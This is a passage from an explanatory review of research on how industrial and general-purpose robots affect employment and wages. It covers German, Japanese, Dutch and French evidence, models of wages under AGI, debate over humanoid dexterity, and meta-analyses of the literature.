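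It is unclear whether young people were worse off. In exposed counties they became more likely to hold a university degree and less likely to have completed an apprenticeship, and their jobs involved less routine work. The change was modest. The graduate share of workers aged 30 or under differed by about a third of a percentage point between a county at the 25th percentile of exposure and one at the 75th. Dauth and colleagues think the long-run effect on young people could be positive, but they did not measure it.

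### New tasks in the same plant

About three-quarters of the increase in factory workers staying at their plant came from workers who moved into a different occupation there. On average, the new occupations paid more, employed more graduates and involved less repetitive work. Dauth and colleagues found no sign that these workers went to university, so the workers must have learned their new work mostly on the job. Many of the tasks they took on already existed at the plant, so the new-task effect explains only part of this shift.

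Dauth and colleagues suggest two reasons why plants kept workers whose tasks robots had taken over. First, firing people in Germany is expensive, and the increase in workers staying at their plants was about twice as large in regions with strong unions. Second, plants that became more productive needed more people for the tasks that robots could not do.

To measure the effect on pay, the economists followed 720,562 factory workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994. They compared workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot growth, which added 26 robots per thousand workers, with workers in one at the 25th percentile, which added 5.5. Over the next 20 years, the more exposed workers spent 171 more days with their original employer. Their total earnings over the period were about €3,400 lower, or 9% of one year's pay, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

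The small average combines a large gain with large losses. The more exposed workers earned an extra 43% of a year's pay from their original employer. They earned less from other employers, by 37% of a year's pay in manufacturing and 15% outside it. Dauth and colleagues conclude that people who had to leave their plant lost earnings and did not easily recover. These figures alone do not prove it, because the group would also earn less from other employers if fewer of its members left their plant. But the more exposed workers worked slightly more days and still earned slightly less, which fits lower pay for those who left.

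The effect on pay depended more on a worker's occupation than on schooling. Machine operators in the more exposed industries lost about 41% of a year's pay over the 20 years, and processing and maintenance workers lost about half as much. Engineers, scientists and managers may have gained a little. Employment in Germany was stable, but some groups of workers did badly.

### Plants that installed their first robot

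A county average combines plants that bought robots with competitors that did not. Müller and Plümpe (2025), in *Wie Roboter die betriebliche Beschäftigungsstruktur verändern*, used a survey of German factories to separate the two. They tracked plants from three years before to one year after they installed their first robot, and compared them with plants that had no robots. Employment at the adopting plants rose by about 5% relative to the others, and hiring by 24% in the year of installation. The numbers of engineers, technicians and managers grew. The number of people in simple manual jobs did not change, but turnover among them rose.

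The adopting plants also employed 12% to 14% more workers aged 20 to 34, which seems to contradict the finding that exposed counties had fewer factory openings for young people. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, the longer study behind these results, Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023) suggest that firms in the same industries that did not adopt robots may have hired fewer young people.

Benmelech and Zator (2023), in *Robots and Firm Investment*, also used German administrative data and found that firms hired more people after they invested in robots. But they estimate that total employment fell modestly in exposed industries and regions. Their result is the most direct evidence from Germany against the claim that new jobs fully replaced the lost ones. As in France and Spain, adopting firms may grow at the expense of competitors, and plants already planning to expand have more reason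 to buy a robot.

### Falling robot prices in Japan

Japanese industry adopted robots at least ten years before industry in any other country, so other countries' robot purchases, the usual instrument, could not predict Japan's. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) used prices instead in *Robots and Employment*. They digitized the Japan Robot Association's surveys, which list the number and value of robots that manufacturers shipped each year from 1978 to 2017, by customer industry and by application, such as welding or assembly. They then divided value by number to get an average price for each application.

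Welding robots became steadily cheaper, while the price of assembly robots fell much less. This affected industries differently. In the early 1980s, makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46% of their robot budget on welding robots and 7% on assembly robots, while makers of electrical machinery spent 3% and 76%. Adachi and colleagues calculated a robot price for each industry i by weighting the price of each application a by its share s of the industry's initial robot spending:

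ln p(i) = Σₐ s(a,i) × ln p(a)

Suppose welding robots become 4% cheaper and assembly robots 1% cheaper. The robot price then falls by about 3.4% for an industry that spends 80% of its robot budget on welding and 20% on assembly, and by 1.6% for an industry with the shares reversed. The economists tested whether employment grew more in industries with larger price falls, adjusting for the age, sex and education of workers, for imports and offshoring, and for investment in software and research. Their estimates for a 1% fall in an industry's robot price are as follows.

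| Outcome | Change after a 1% fall in robot price |
|---|---|
| Robots in use | +1.54% |
| Employment | +0.44% |
| Real output | +0.62% |
| Sales within Japan | +0.83% |
| Exports | no clear change |
| Price of the industry's products, excluding electrical machinery | −0.26% |

High-school graduates, university graduates, women, workers under 35 and workers over 50 all gained, and by similar amounts.

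A boom in car sales could affect both the price of welding robots and the number of car workers, so Adachi and colleagues repeated the calculation with the prices that other industries paid, and then with the prices of exported robots. The employment gain was 0.53% in the first case and 0.41% in the second. It was 0.83% when they left out the electrical and transport industries, the two biggest buyers of robots.

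### How larger output can outweigh displacement

Robots were a tiny part of Japanese production costs, so a 1% cut in their price could not by itself have made products much cheaper. Adachi and colleagues' explanation is that the same technical progress that made robots cheaper also let them take over more tasks, and that each new task lowered costs further. In their model, the change in an industry's employment, relative to other industries, is:

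change in employment = −(share of work lost to robots) + (ε − σ) × (fall in production cost)

The first term is the displacement effect. In the second term, ε measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and σ measures how easily the factory can replace one task with more of another. If σ is high, the factory shifts toward the tasks that robots have made cheaper and needs fewer people for the rest.

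Suppose robots take over 3% of an industry's work and lower its costs by 2%. If tasks have to be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, employment rises if sales grow by more than 1.5% for each 1% drop in costs (ε > 1.5). If ε is 2, sales grow by 4%, and employment ends up about 1% higher after subtracting the 3% of work that robots took over.

The Japanese estimates fit this account. Prices fell, output grew, and employment grew by less than output, as expected if robots do more of the work but sales rise enough that firms still need more workers. In percentage terms, output rose more than twice as much as prices fell, although the two estimates cover slightly different years and industries. Adachi and colleagues could not measure displacement separately, so the explanation is inferred from the changes in prices, output and employment together.

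The gains may be less solid than the main figures suggest. The data contain only 13 industries in eight five-year periods. When the economists leave out the last five years, the employment estimate halves to 0.22% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. When they leave out the first five years as well, it falls to zero. Adjusting robot prices for improving quality leaves a gain of only 0.02% to 0.04% for each 1% fall in price. This estimate is smaller partly because the adjusted price fell much faster, so each 1% fall corresponds to less technical progress.

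### Regional gains in Japan

Adachi and colleagues also compared Japanese commuting zones over 15-year periods to set their results against the American ones. One more robot per thousand workers raised a zone's employment by 1.9%, compared with a fall of 1.7% in the United States. The standard error is 0.95, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly 4%. Manufacturing employment rose by 5.9%, with no clear change in other sectors. This is the reverse of the German pattern, so Japan did not need growth in service jobs to make up for losses in manufacturing.

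The zone's population rose 1.8%, almost as much as its employment, so the share of residents with a job did not change. Average hours fell 1.9%, which offset the rise in the number of workers and left the total amount of work in the exposed zones about the same. Hourly pay rose 4.0%, so workers earned more while working shorter hours.

The gains do not show that robots increased total employment in Japan. In a 2021 column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the same economists compared robots to magnets that kept workers from leaving for other regions. If robots kept people in one zone who would otherwise have worked in another, part of the first zone's measured gain is the second zone's loss. The comparison between industries also misses any change common to all of them.

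### Conditions behind the gains

The German and Japanese results depended on customers buying more when prices fell. The 2021 column credited Japan's exports of cars and electrical goods, but the later analysis found that the growth came from sales within Japan. This makes the lesson easier to apply elsewhere, because countries cannot all increase their share of world exports at once. But it still depends on demand rising when prices fall. Cheaper cars can attract many new buyers, but a hospital will not need much more floor cleaning just because the cleaning costs less.

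Employers in both countries also moved people to other work. Large Japanese manufacturers offered long-term employment, paid by seniority and rotated workers through different jobs, so a welder who lost a task could expect another one at the same company. According to Adachi and colleagues, one early Kawasaki robot line took over the hard, dirty and dangerous work of 20 welders across two shifts. Managers at three Japanese robot makers told the economists that factories adopted robots early because workers did not lose their jobs as a result. In Germany, legal protection for workers and the cost of layoffs had a similar effect.

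The German adjustment also depended on time and on service firms that were hiring. Exposed counties added robots gradually over 20 years, so plants could cut their workforces largely by hiring fewer beginners, and young people could choose a different education. A technology that spread through the same workplaces in five years would affect many mid-career workers, a group for whom German service firms provided almost no new jobs.

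### Humanoids and labor shortages

The data in these studies end before companies began selling humanoids, so applying the findings to general-purpose robots requires inference. The optimistic argument is that a warehouse that uses humanoids to unload trucks will have lower costs, win more orders and need more people for the tasks robots do badly. On this view, its managers will prefer to move experienced staff to those tasks, and will buy more maintenance, software and security from other firms. Adachi and colleagues took a similar view of technology in general in a 2021 column, writing that human work could coexist with future labor-replacing technology such as AI.

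Labor shortages strengthen the argument. Benmelech and Zator found that firms invest in robots when they struggle to find workers, which limits how many existing workers the robots displace. Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023), in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, found that plants short of labor were more likely to go on to adopt robots, as were large plants and exporters. Humanoids might be better suited to filling vacancies than industrial robots such as welding arms, because an employer could put one on a night shift without rebuilding the workplace. As the workforce ages in Germany, Japan and elsewhere, more employers will have vacancies they can't fill.

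However, jobs often stay vacant because the pay is too low. An employer who cannot fill a night shift at the current wage might fill it at a higher one, and a robot removes the pressure to raise pay. No one is laid off, but workers miss a raise, and young people entering the workforce find fewer openings, as they did in German manufacturing.

Müller and Plümpe doubt the shortage argument for another reason. Robots would have to replace young workers to solve a shortage of them, but German plants that adopted robots hired more young people, apparently because they adapted more easily to the new tasks that came with the machines. Müller and Plümpe therefore expect a lack of young people in low- and medium-skilled jobs to slow the spread of robots.

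Employers with no young recruits could still adopt general-purpose robots if the robots become easy enough to use. A robot that learns a job from a few demonstrations needs fewer technicians to program and maintain it. But needing fewer technicians would also remove some of the new work that helped German plants grow after they installed robots.

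## The views that the old pattern will not apply

Some people reject industrial robots as a guide to the effects of general-purpose robots, but for opposite reasons. One group expects much larger losses, spread across whole countries. Economic models of very capable AI partly support this view. In these models, wages rise while machines take over many tasks, then fall steeply once machines can do nearly all of them. The other group, which includes some roboticists, expects little effect on jobs for decades. They argue that today's robots lack human dexterity, endanger people nearby and will lose most factory work to single-purpose machines.

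### From many tasks to nearly all tasks

*What will happen to all the jobs* (2026), from the think tank RethinkX, makes a blunt case for nationwide job losses. It predicts that humanoids will at first do dangerous, dull or unfilled work, which will give the false impression that robots only help workers. Later they will take over one task after another until whole jobs disappear. It expects new work to appear, such as sorting the garbage in old landfills, but predicts that robots will do that too. RethinkX compares workers to horses, which went from pulling most road traffic to pulling almost none in about 15 years.

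The analogy leaves out the economics, which Korinek and Suh (2024) work out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh break work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the entries in a job description, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Walking on two legs over rough ground takes far more than adding numbers. As computers improve, the boundary between tasks machines can do and tasks only people can do moves up the ranking, much as θ does in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of industrial robots. But here the ranking covers the whole economy, and the question is what happens as the boundary nears the top.

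Write Φ for the share of tasks that machines can do, L for the amount of labor and K for the amount of machine capacity, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of work. Doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. People then earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as:

Φ < K / (K + L)

Suppose an economy has ten units of machine capacity for each unit of labor. When machines can do half of all tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much work as each task that only people can do. Human work is the bottleneck, so an extra worker is worth far more than an extra machine. When machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%, the ten units of machine capacity are spread over those tasks and the one unit of labor covers the remaining eleventh. Every task then gets the same amount of work, and human work is no longer the bottleneck.

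Korinek and Suh calculated wages for this case, assuming that tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. In their model, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%, returning to what workers would earn without machines. So decades of rising wages would not rule out a later collapse, and the gains in Germany and Japan could have come from the stage when automation still helps workers.

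The argument also implies a weaker new-task effect. In Korinek and Suh's account, a new job is a new combination of old atomistic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, which consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. The made-to-measure service at the bicycle-rack factory likewise combines traveling to a site, measuring it, talking to a customer and drawing a design. If machines can already do each of those things, the factory has little reason to hire people for the new service.

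### The race between automation and investment

An economy can postpone the fall in wages by building more machines. A larger stock of machines, K, raises the threshold because it makes human work scarcer relative to machine work. Korinek and Suh simulated four paths in which households save part of their income to pay for the machines.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
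| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never to zero | Grow about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after year 20 | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Most disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The main objection to the forecast of nationwide losses, in the first row, comes from the same model as the forecast. Wages can rise forever if some necessary tasks always remain beyond machines, provided that in the long run the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than the stock of machines grows. With the values in the simulations, the share can shrink by up to 18% a year, but this assumes that the stock of machines also grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. If investment were slower,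 much slower automation would be enough to lower wages.

The last row is the best reply to the objection. A long tail of human tasks eventually protects wages, but a burst of automation can still push them down for years while investment catches up. The model is also optimistic for workers in one respect, since it assumes a displaced worker can move to any remaining task. When Korinek and Suh allowed for differences in skill, they found that a shrinking group of workers could earn rising wages while most of the workforce lost out.

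### Bottlenecks and the ceiling on wages

Restrepo, who estimated the American losses with Acemoglu, has also modeled how the economy would work after AGI. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes that enough computing power can replicate any human work. This includes physical work, because computers would control whatever machinery it needs.

Some of that work is "bottleneck" work, without which the economy cannot keep growing. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, moving goods and maintaining infrastructure. "Supplementary" work, such as hospitality, design and the arts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. If only people delivered goods while computing power expanded everywhere else, deliveries would hold back growth and their price would rise until it was cheaper to automate them. Machines therefore end up doing all the bottleneck work, alone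 or alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

The wage for bottleneck work then settles at:

wage = A × computing power needed to replace the worker

Restrepo measures the value of computing power by the extra output that the economy gets from one more unit of it. For physical work, he treats computing power and energy as a bundle. Suppose the bundle that replaces a delivery driver costs $20 an hour. Employers will not keep paying a driver more than $20 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. If nobody has automated a waiter's work, the waiter earns less than automation would cost, because otherwise somebody would have automated it.

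Pay under this rule is positive but stops growing with the economy. If the work of all people is worth 100 units of computing power and the economy has another 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If the economy has another 9,900 units, they receive 1%. The owners of the computing power receive the rest, so Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of some computing power.

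Fortune (2026) reported that the model predicts AI will not automate most human work because that work isn't important enough. In the chapter, this is only an "intriguing possibility", and the ceiling on wages also applies to that work.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, since they could always withdraw and produce the old way. But the proof compares AGI with an economy in which computers do no work, and it assumes that no other resource is scarce. Korinek and Suh found a worse outcome when production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. With minerals taking 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years and lost their advantage over machines after about 25, even under business as usual. Restrepo expects AGI to ease such shortages by expanding the supply of land and energy.

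People might also refuse to let machines do some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would keep refusing, arguing that a parent with a sick child would not turn down a far better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. In his view, the preference for people only raises the cost of replacing them. The two positions differ on whether people would refuse a machine at any price or only at today's quality. Care work is a likely test of this, since general-purpose robots might eventually compete there.

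Neither model includes towns or regions, so the prediction that losses would be nationwide rests on the range of tasks that a general-purpose robot could learn. The models also leave out robot bodies, which someone has to build, power and repair, and this could affect the speed of the change. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually when computing power is scarce, because firms automate the easiest tasks first, but that when know-how is scarce, each breakthrough takes effect at once and can abruptly cut some workers' pay. A robot foundation model can spread as quickly as other software, but the machines cannot, so wages for manual work would probably adjust gradually.

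### Why human dexterity may be decades away

The models assume that machines will learn nearly every task. Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks this is far off for work done by hand. He now sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the humanoid makers he criticizes.

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the case for humanoids depends on their hands. Humanoids are supposed to do existing jobs without changes to the workplace, so they have to handle things as well as people do. But the standard robot hand is still a pair of fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

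He considers touch the larger problem. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. He describes a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took four times as long. She still lit the match, so the demonstration is better evidence that touch makes people faster than that the task is impossible without it.

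Robotics companies hope their robots will learn dexterity from large amounts of data, as other kinds of AI learned language and vision. Brooks argues that those successes depended on engineers first finding the right way to represent the signal. Speech recognition, for example, built on decades of telephone engineers' work on which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Video shows how a hand moves but not how hard it presses, so he considers training on video alone an expensive mistake. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

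As of July 2026, Brooks still expected that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. He also wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had shown a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, or one that could reliably help an old person out of bed.

One theory holds that manual work should be among the last to be automated. It draws on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines can easily do much of what people find hard, such as mathematics, but cannot easily do much of what people find easy, such as picking up a chess piece. One explanation is that evolution had far longer to perfect human movement than human reasoning. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had AI models score about 19,000 work tasks on this basis, and on how much training data is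 available and how much unwritten know-how the tasks need. Management and science jobs scored as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the hardest. This result follows largely from the theory used to produce the scores, so it does not confirm the theory. It does imply that displaced office workers could look for manual jobs, the reverse of what happened with industrial robots.

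### Safety, cost and specialized machines

A humanoid that works beside people also has to be safe when it falls. Brooks explains that current models balance by driving their legs with powerful motors, so a falling robot can hit someone with a fast-moving metal limb. Doubling every dimension of a robot gives it eight times the mass, and eight times the energy at the same speed, so small humanoids that seem harmless are a poor guide to the danger of full-size ones. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from a large robot that is walking.

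Employers can put a humanoid behind a fence, as they do with welding arms, but it then loses much of its advantage because it no longer works among people and has to compete with fixed arms that cannot fall over. A representative of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, commented under the essay that fenced areas were a normal way to start. The company considered 24 months, or until around autumn 2027, a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave them. Brooks replied that any timeline can be called conservative until it proves wrong.

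Robot prices may not fall as computer chip prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that a robot lifting real loads needs motors and a frame of a certain size. Today's machines might be four times larger than necessary, so the price might eventually fall to a quarter. Even that drop would make a robot 75% cheaper than a worker, if the two now cost the same and the robot's whole hourly cost fell in proportion. That saving is above the threshold of about 63% at which robots start to raise employment in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. In Restrepo's model of AGI, the cost of replacing a worker sets the pay for essential work, so a lower limit on robot prices would also limit how far those wages could fall.

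Even good humanoids would face competition from specialized machines. Brett Adcock, the head of the humanoid company Figure, describes the choice as one between millions of kinds of robots for separate tasks and one humanoid for all of them. One design made in huge numbers could be cheaper, and buyers would not have to rebuild anything. Brooks expects specialized designs to win. Wheels are safer than legs on a flat floor, and suction cups pick up parcels better than fingers do. Shippers have switched to soft packaging that suction cups can grip more easily, which suggests that companies will alter the work to suit a cheap machine when doing so is profitable. Brooks predicts that robots in 15 years will have wheels, one to three arms and various grippers, and that people will still call them humanoids.

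Brooks's last argument is that new technologies spread slowly. A self-driving car drove on a German freeway in 1987, yet in 2026 Waymo was licensed to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the city's traffic. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, that hardware takes longer, and that technologies such as electricity and container shipping needed over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he called this the mistake of believing that "this time is different". The reader may be right about humanoids, because their makers are trying to build a machine that fits into existing buildings, whereas container ships needed new ports and electric lights needed power lines.

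### Answers from robot developers

Developers have produced results that count against the argument about dexterity. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of household tasks that he thought current methods could not handle, such as spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and turning a key in a lock. Holson believed home robots were 15 years away, but robots passed many of the tests within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

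Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, took up the challenge in December 2025 by giving its latest model further training on the tasks. Holson had expected peanut butter to require a sense of force, and keys to require a hand with many fingers, but the robots used only cameras and simple pincer grippers. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying "I was wrong on all those counts". This is the most damaging evidence against Brooks because it contradicts his claim that these methods cannot learn such tasks and comes from someone who shared his doubts.

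Video has also turned out to be more useful than he expected. Physical Intelligence reported in the same month that its larger models were better at learning from videos of people. NVIDIA's later tests with human video point the same way, but its robots also learned from remote-control data, so the tests don't settle whether video alone is enough. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, two Physical Intelligence researchers say that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than their hardware has.

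Brooks's stronger reply is that a demonstration doesn't show that a robot is ready to be sold. Success after further training on particular tasks shows that a robot can learn them, but not that it could do them all day in an unfamiliar kitchen. His estimate of when humanoids will be profitable depends on reliability and safety as much as on dexterity, and the Olympics didn't test reliability or safety over a working shift.

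Brooks's prediction about the shape of robots matters less for jobs than his predictions that they will learn slowly and that companies will take decades to install them. A robot foundation model does not need a humanoid body. If wheeled machines with pincers learn most of the tasks in a warehouse, the workers there face the same competition as they would from humanoids.

### Five points in dispute

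Much of the disagreement, both between these two groups and with the economists who rely on American, German or Japanese evidence, comes down to five points:

1. Why studies of industrial robots found losses in some countries and gains in others. If the methods explain the gap, the figures from any one country are a weak basis for a forecast. If national conditions explain it, they might produce the same differences again.
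2. How concentrated the effects would be, since general-purpose robots might affect nearly every town at once.
3. How fast companies will adopt the robots, and at what cost. RethinkX thinks that they are approaching the cost of human labor across much of the economy, while Brooks expects decades of slow installation.
4. Whether service jobs can absorb displaced workers, given that general-purpose robots might do some of that service work too.
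5. How far institutions and politics would change the outcome, including unions, labor law and the way people in affected places vote.

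## Why studies of industrial robots disagree

Economists who pool the results of dozens of studies find that industrial robots have had almost no average effect on employment or wages. That average combines losses in the United States with better results elsewhere, and growth at firms that buy robots with decline at their competitors. A study of the firms that installed robots and a study of a whole industry or region can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Results also depend on the years covered and on what counts as a robot. These differences explain much of the disagreement, but the United States did worse than Germany and Japan even when economists compared whole regions in each country. The best-supported explanation is that the industries that bought robots, especially carmakers, had more room to increase sales in some countries than in others.

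### Averages near zero

A meta-analysis combines the estimates of many earlier studies and tests what makes them differ. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, found a minimal effect on employment and wages overall, with worse results in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, also found a wage effect close to zero. Two reviews from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand agree: Tier (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Robotics upon Labour Employment*, and Logchies, Coupé and Reed (2024), in *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?*

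| Review | Outcome | Studies | Estimates | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarascio and colleagues | Employment | 33 | 644 | Minimal |
| Tier | Employment | 32 | 2,438 | No clear effect |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Wages | 19 | 195 | Minimal |
| Jurkat and colleagues | Wages | 55 | 2,468 | Close to zero |
| Logchies and colleagues | Wages | 52 | 2,586 | No clear sizeable effect |

The original studies use different units, such as jobs per robot or hours worked per dollar of investment. To combine them, reviewers can convert each estimate into a partial correlation coefficient, r:

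r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. The result lies between −1 and 1, and zero means no relationship. *Will robot replace workers?* (2024), an earlier version of Guarascio and colleagues' review, reports an average of −0.02 for employment and −0.03 for wages. Squaring −0.02 gives 0.0004, so robots would account for about 0.04% of the variation in employment that a study's other variables leave unexplained.

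*Technology and jobs* (2022), a broader review, counted studies instead of averaging their results. Of the studies on robots, 36% supported a positive net effect on employment and 21% a negative one. The review concludes that this undermines the case for taxing robots. But a simple count cannot support that conclusion, because it gives a study of a few growing firms the same weight as a study of a whole country.

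### What the average can hide

A coefficient near zero is possible even if each robot displaces many people. The coefficient measures how closely employment follows robot numbers, and where robots are rare they explain little of the change in employment. Benmelech and Zator calculate that robots make up less than 0.3% of spending on equipment, and that employment in the more exposed German industries and regions grew only about 0.03% a year more slowly. But they describe their estimate per robot as similar in order of magnitude to Acemoglu and Restrepo's for the United States.

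The coefficient also shrinks as the sample grows, if the ratio of the estimate to its standard error stays the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimate is about 4.3 times its standard error, which gives an r of roughly −0.16 with 722 commuting zones. The same ratio in a study of 100,000 workers gives −0.014. Averaging over both kinds of study therefore gives little information about how many jobs are lost per robot.

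Gains and losses can also cancel out. Guarascio and colleagues found clearly better employment effects for non-routine jobs than for routine ones. Average wages cover only people who still have a job, so if a robot displaces a factory's lowest-paid workers, the average goes up. Consistent with this, *Automation and Taxation* (2021), which covers 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016, found weak evidence that in the industries most open to automation, employment fell and wages rose as robots spread.

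Averaging the estimates also does not remove the flaws that many of them share. The 644 employment estimates come from only 33 studies, and Tier found that 84.5% of the estimates in a similar collection relied on the IFR's robot counts. The IFR counts a robot from the early 1990s the same as a far more capable recent one. Researchers who estimate regional effects also have to assume that each industry's robots are spread evenly among its workers.

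### Publication bias

Researchers and journals may prefer results that are statistically significant or that fit a popular theory, and leave other results unpublished. Reviewers look for this by comparing imprecise estimates with precise ones. Chance should scatter the imprecise estimates evenly on both sides of the precise ones. If most of them fall on the negative side, some positive ones have probably gone missing. Guarascio and colleagues tested for this with the equation:

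r = β₀ + β₁ × SE

SE is the standard error of each coefficient. β₁ measures the bias, and β₀ estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study would find.

None of six versions of the test showed significant bias in the employment estimates, and the most precise of those estimates averaged between −0.004 and +0.007. For wages, three of the six versions showed a bias toward negative results. The most precise wage estimates averaged about −0.005, compared with −0.027 for all wage estimates, so most of the apparent wage loss disappeared.

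The other reviews are less clear. Tier found no bias in the employment literature. *Do robots decrease humans' wages?*, the Canterbury thesis, reports inconsistent results. Jurkat and colleagues found little bias in general, except that authors writing about the United States were more likely to publish negative wage results.

That finding is directly relevant to the gap between countries because it suggests that American wage studies as a whole exaggerate the losses. It also weakens any argument based on how many American studies agree. Guarascio and colleagues point out that researchers tend to copy influential papers, including their instruments, so later studies may repeat the same mistakes. None of this refutes Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimate, which should be judged on its design.

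### Growing firms and shrinking competitors

Most studies of individual firms find that robot buyers hire more people, while many studies of industries and regions find job losses. Both can be true. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, 200 of them at a firm that buys robots and 800 at its competitors. The firm cuts its prices, wins orders from its competitors and grows by 4%, or 8 jobs. The competitors shrink by 3%, or 24 jobs, so the industry as a whole loses 16 jobs.

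A study of the firm that buys robots finds that its employment grew by 4%. A study that compares the firm with its competitors finds an advantage of 7 percentage points, which overstates the firm's growth because its competitors shrank. A study of the whole industry finds a loss of 16 jobs, or 1.6%. All three results are correct, but only the industry study shows whether the total number of jobs fell.

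Studies from several countries fit this pattern. In France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found slightly positive effects at firms that bought robots. But a 20% increase in an industry's robot adoption lowered its employment by about 3.2%, according to a summary by Guarascio and colleagues. In Spain, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found that firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 2016 created jobs and raised output while their competitors lost ground. In *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025) report that American plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 increased employment by 15% compared with similar plants, and that plants without robots lost workers.

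Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, linked customs records of robot imports to tax records of firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Only 218 of about 47,000 firms counted as adopters, but they employed 6.8% of the workers.

Compared with similar firms, the adopters increased their output by 14.9% and total hours worked by 4.3%. Each unit of output therefore took about 9% less labor, and workers' share of the firms' income fell by 4.6 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in the market share of competitors with robots lowered the output of firms without robots by 4.4% and their hours by 6%.

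Regional studies capture both sides of this shift when the competitors are in the same country, because they count every car town as exposed, whether or not its own plant bought robots. They miss jobs lost at foreign competitors. German carmakers sell worldwide, so their robots may have displaced some jobs in other countries. This would make the German results look better than the overall effect, but the German study did not test for it.

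### Gains and losses among workers

A firm's total employment can rise while some of its workers become worse off. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen separated "directly affected" workers, whose tasks a robot could take over, from everyone else. They defined this group in three ways, with similar results: people in routine blue-collar jobs, people in occupations such as welding that match what robots do, and people with little schooling.

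After a firm adopted robots, the hourly wages of directly affected workers fell by about 5.4% and those of other workers rose by about 3.4%. Directly affected workers also worked fewer hours and were less likely to stay employed. These workers, who did routine blue-collar jobs, made up only about 9% of the workforce at these firms. The average wage therefore rose by between 2% and 3%, and a study of average wages alone would find that robots benefited workers.

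Much of the difference between the two groups reflects who already worked at these firms. When the economists added worker fixed effects, which compare each person's pay with the same person's pay at other times, the loss fell to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. They describe both effects as falling by about half, although the loss fell by about four-fifths. They found that, before the robots arrived, adopting firms employed people with higher earning potential in jobs that robots could not do. Adoption did not significantly change the makeup of the workforce.

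Studies that compare different people exaggerate both the gains and the losses, while those that follow the same people find smaller effects. Even the smaller figures are incomplete, because people who leave work altogether no longer have a wage to measure, and the economists could not estimate long-term effects from only twelve years of data. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* cites research in which some workers who left employment after robots arrived later received disability benefits.

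### Robots and other factory equipment

Two teams of economists used the same French records and reached opposite conclusions about whether automation creates jobs. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found positive effects on employment, even for unskilled production workers. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found job losses. Aghion's team measured automation by investment in all types of industrial equipment, while Bonfiglioli's team measured it by imports of industrial robots.

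Bonfiglioli and colleagues studied 57,110 manufacturing firms between 1994 and 2013, of which 859 imported robots. In a simple comparison, firms employed about 11% more people after they began importing robots than would otherwise be expected. But these firms had been growing faster than others for five years before they bought their first robot, and their lead in employment growth gradually disappeared afterward. Rising orders probably led them both to hire people and to buy robots.

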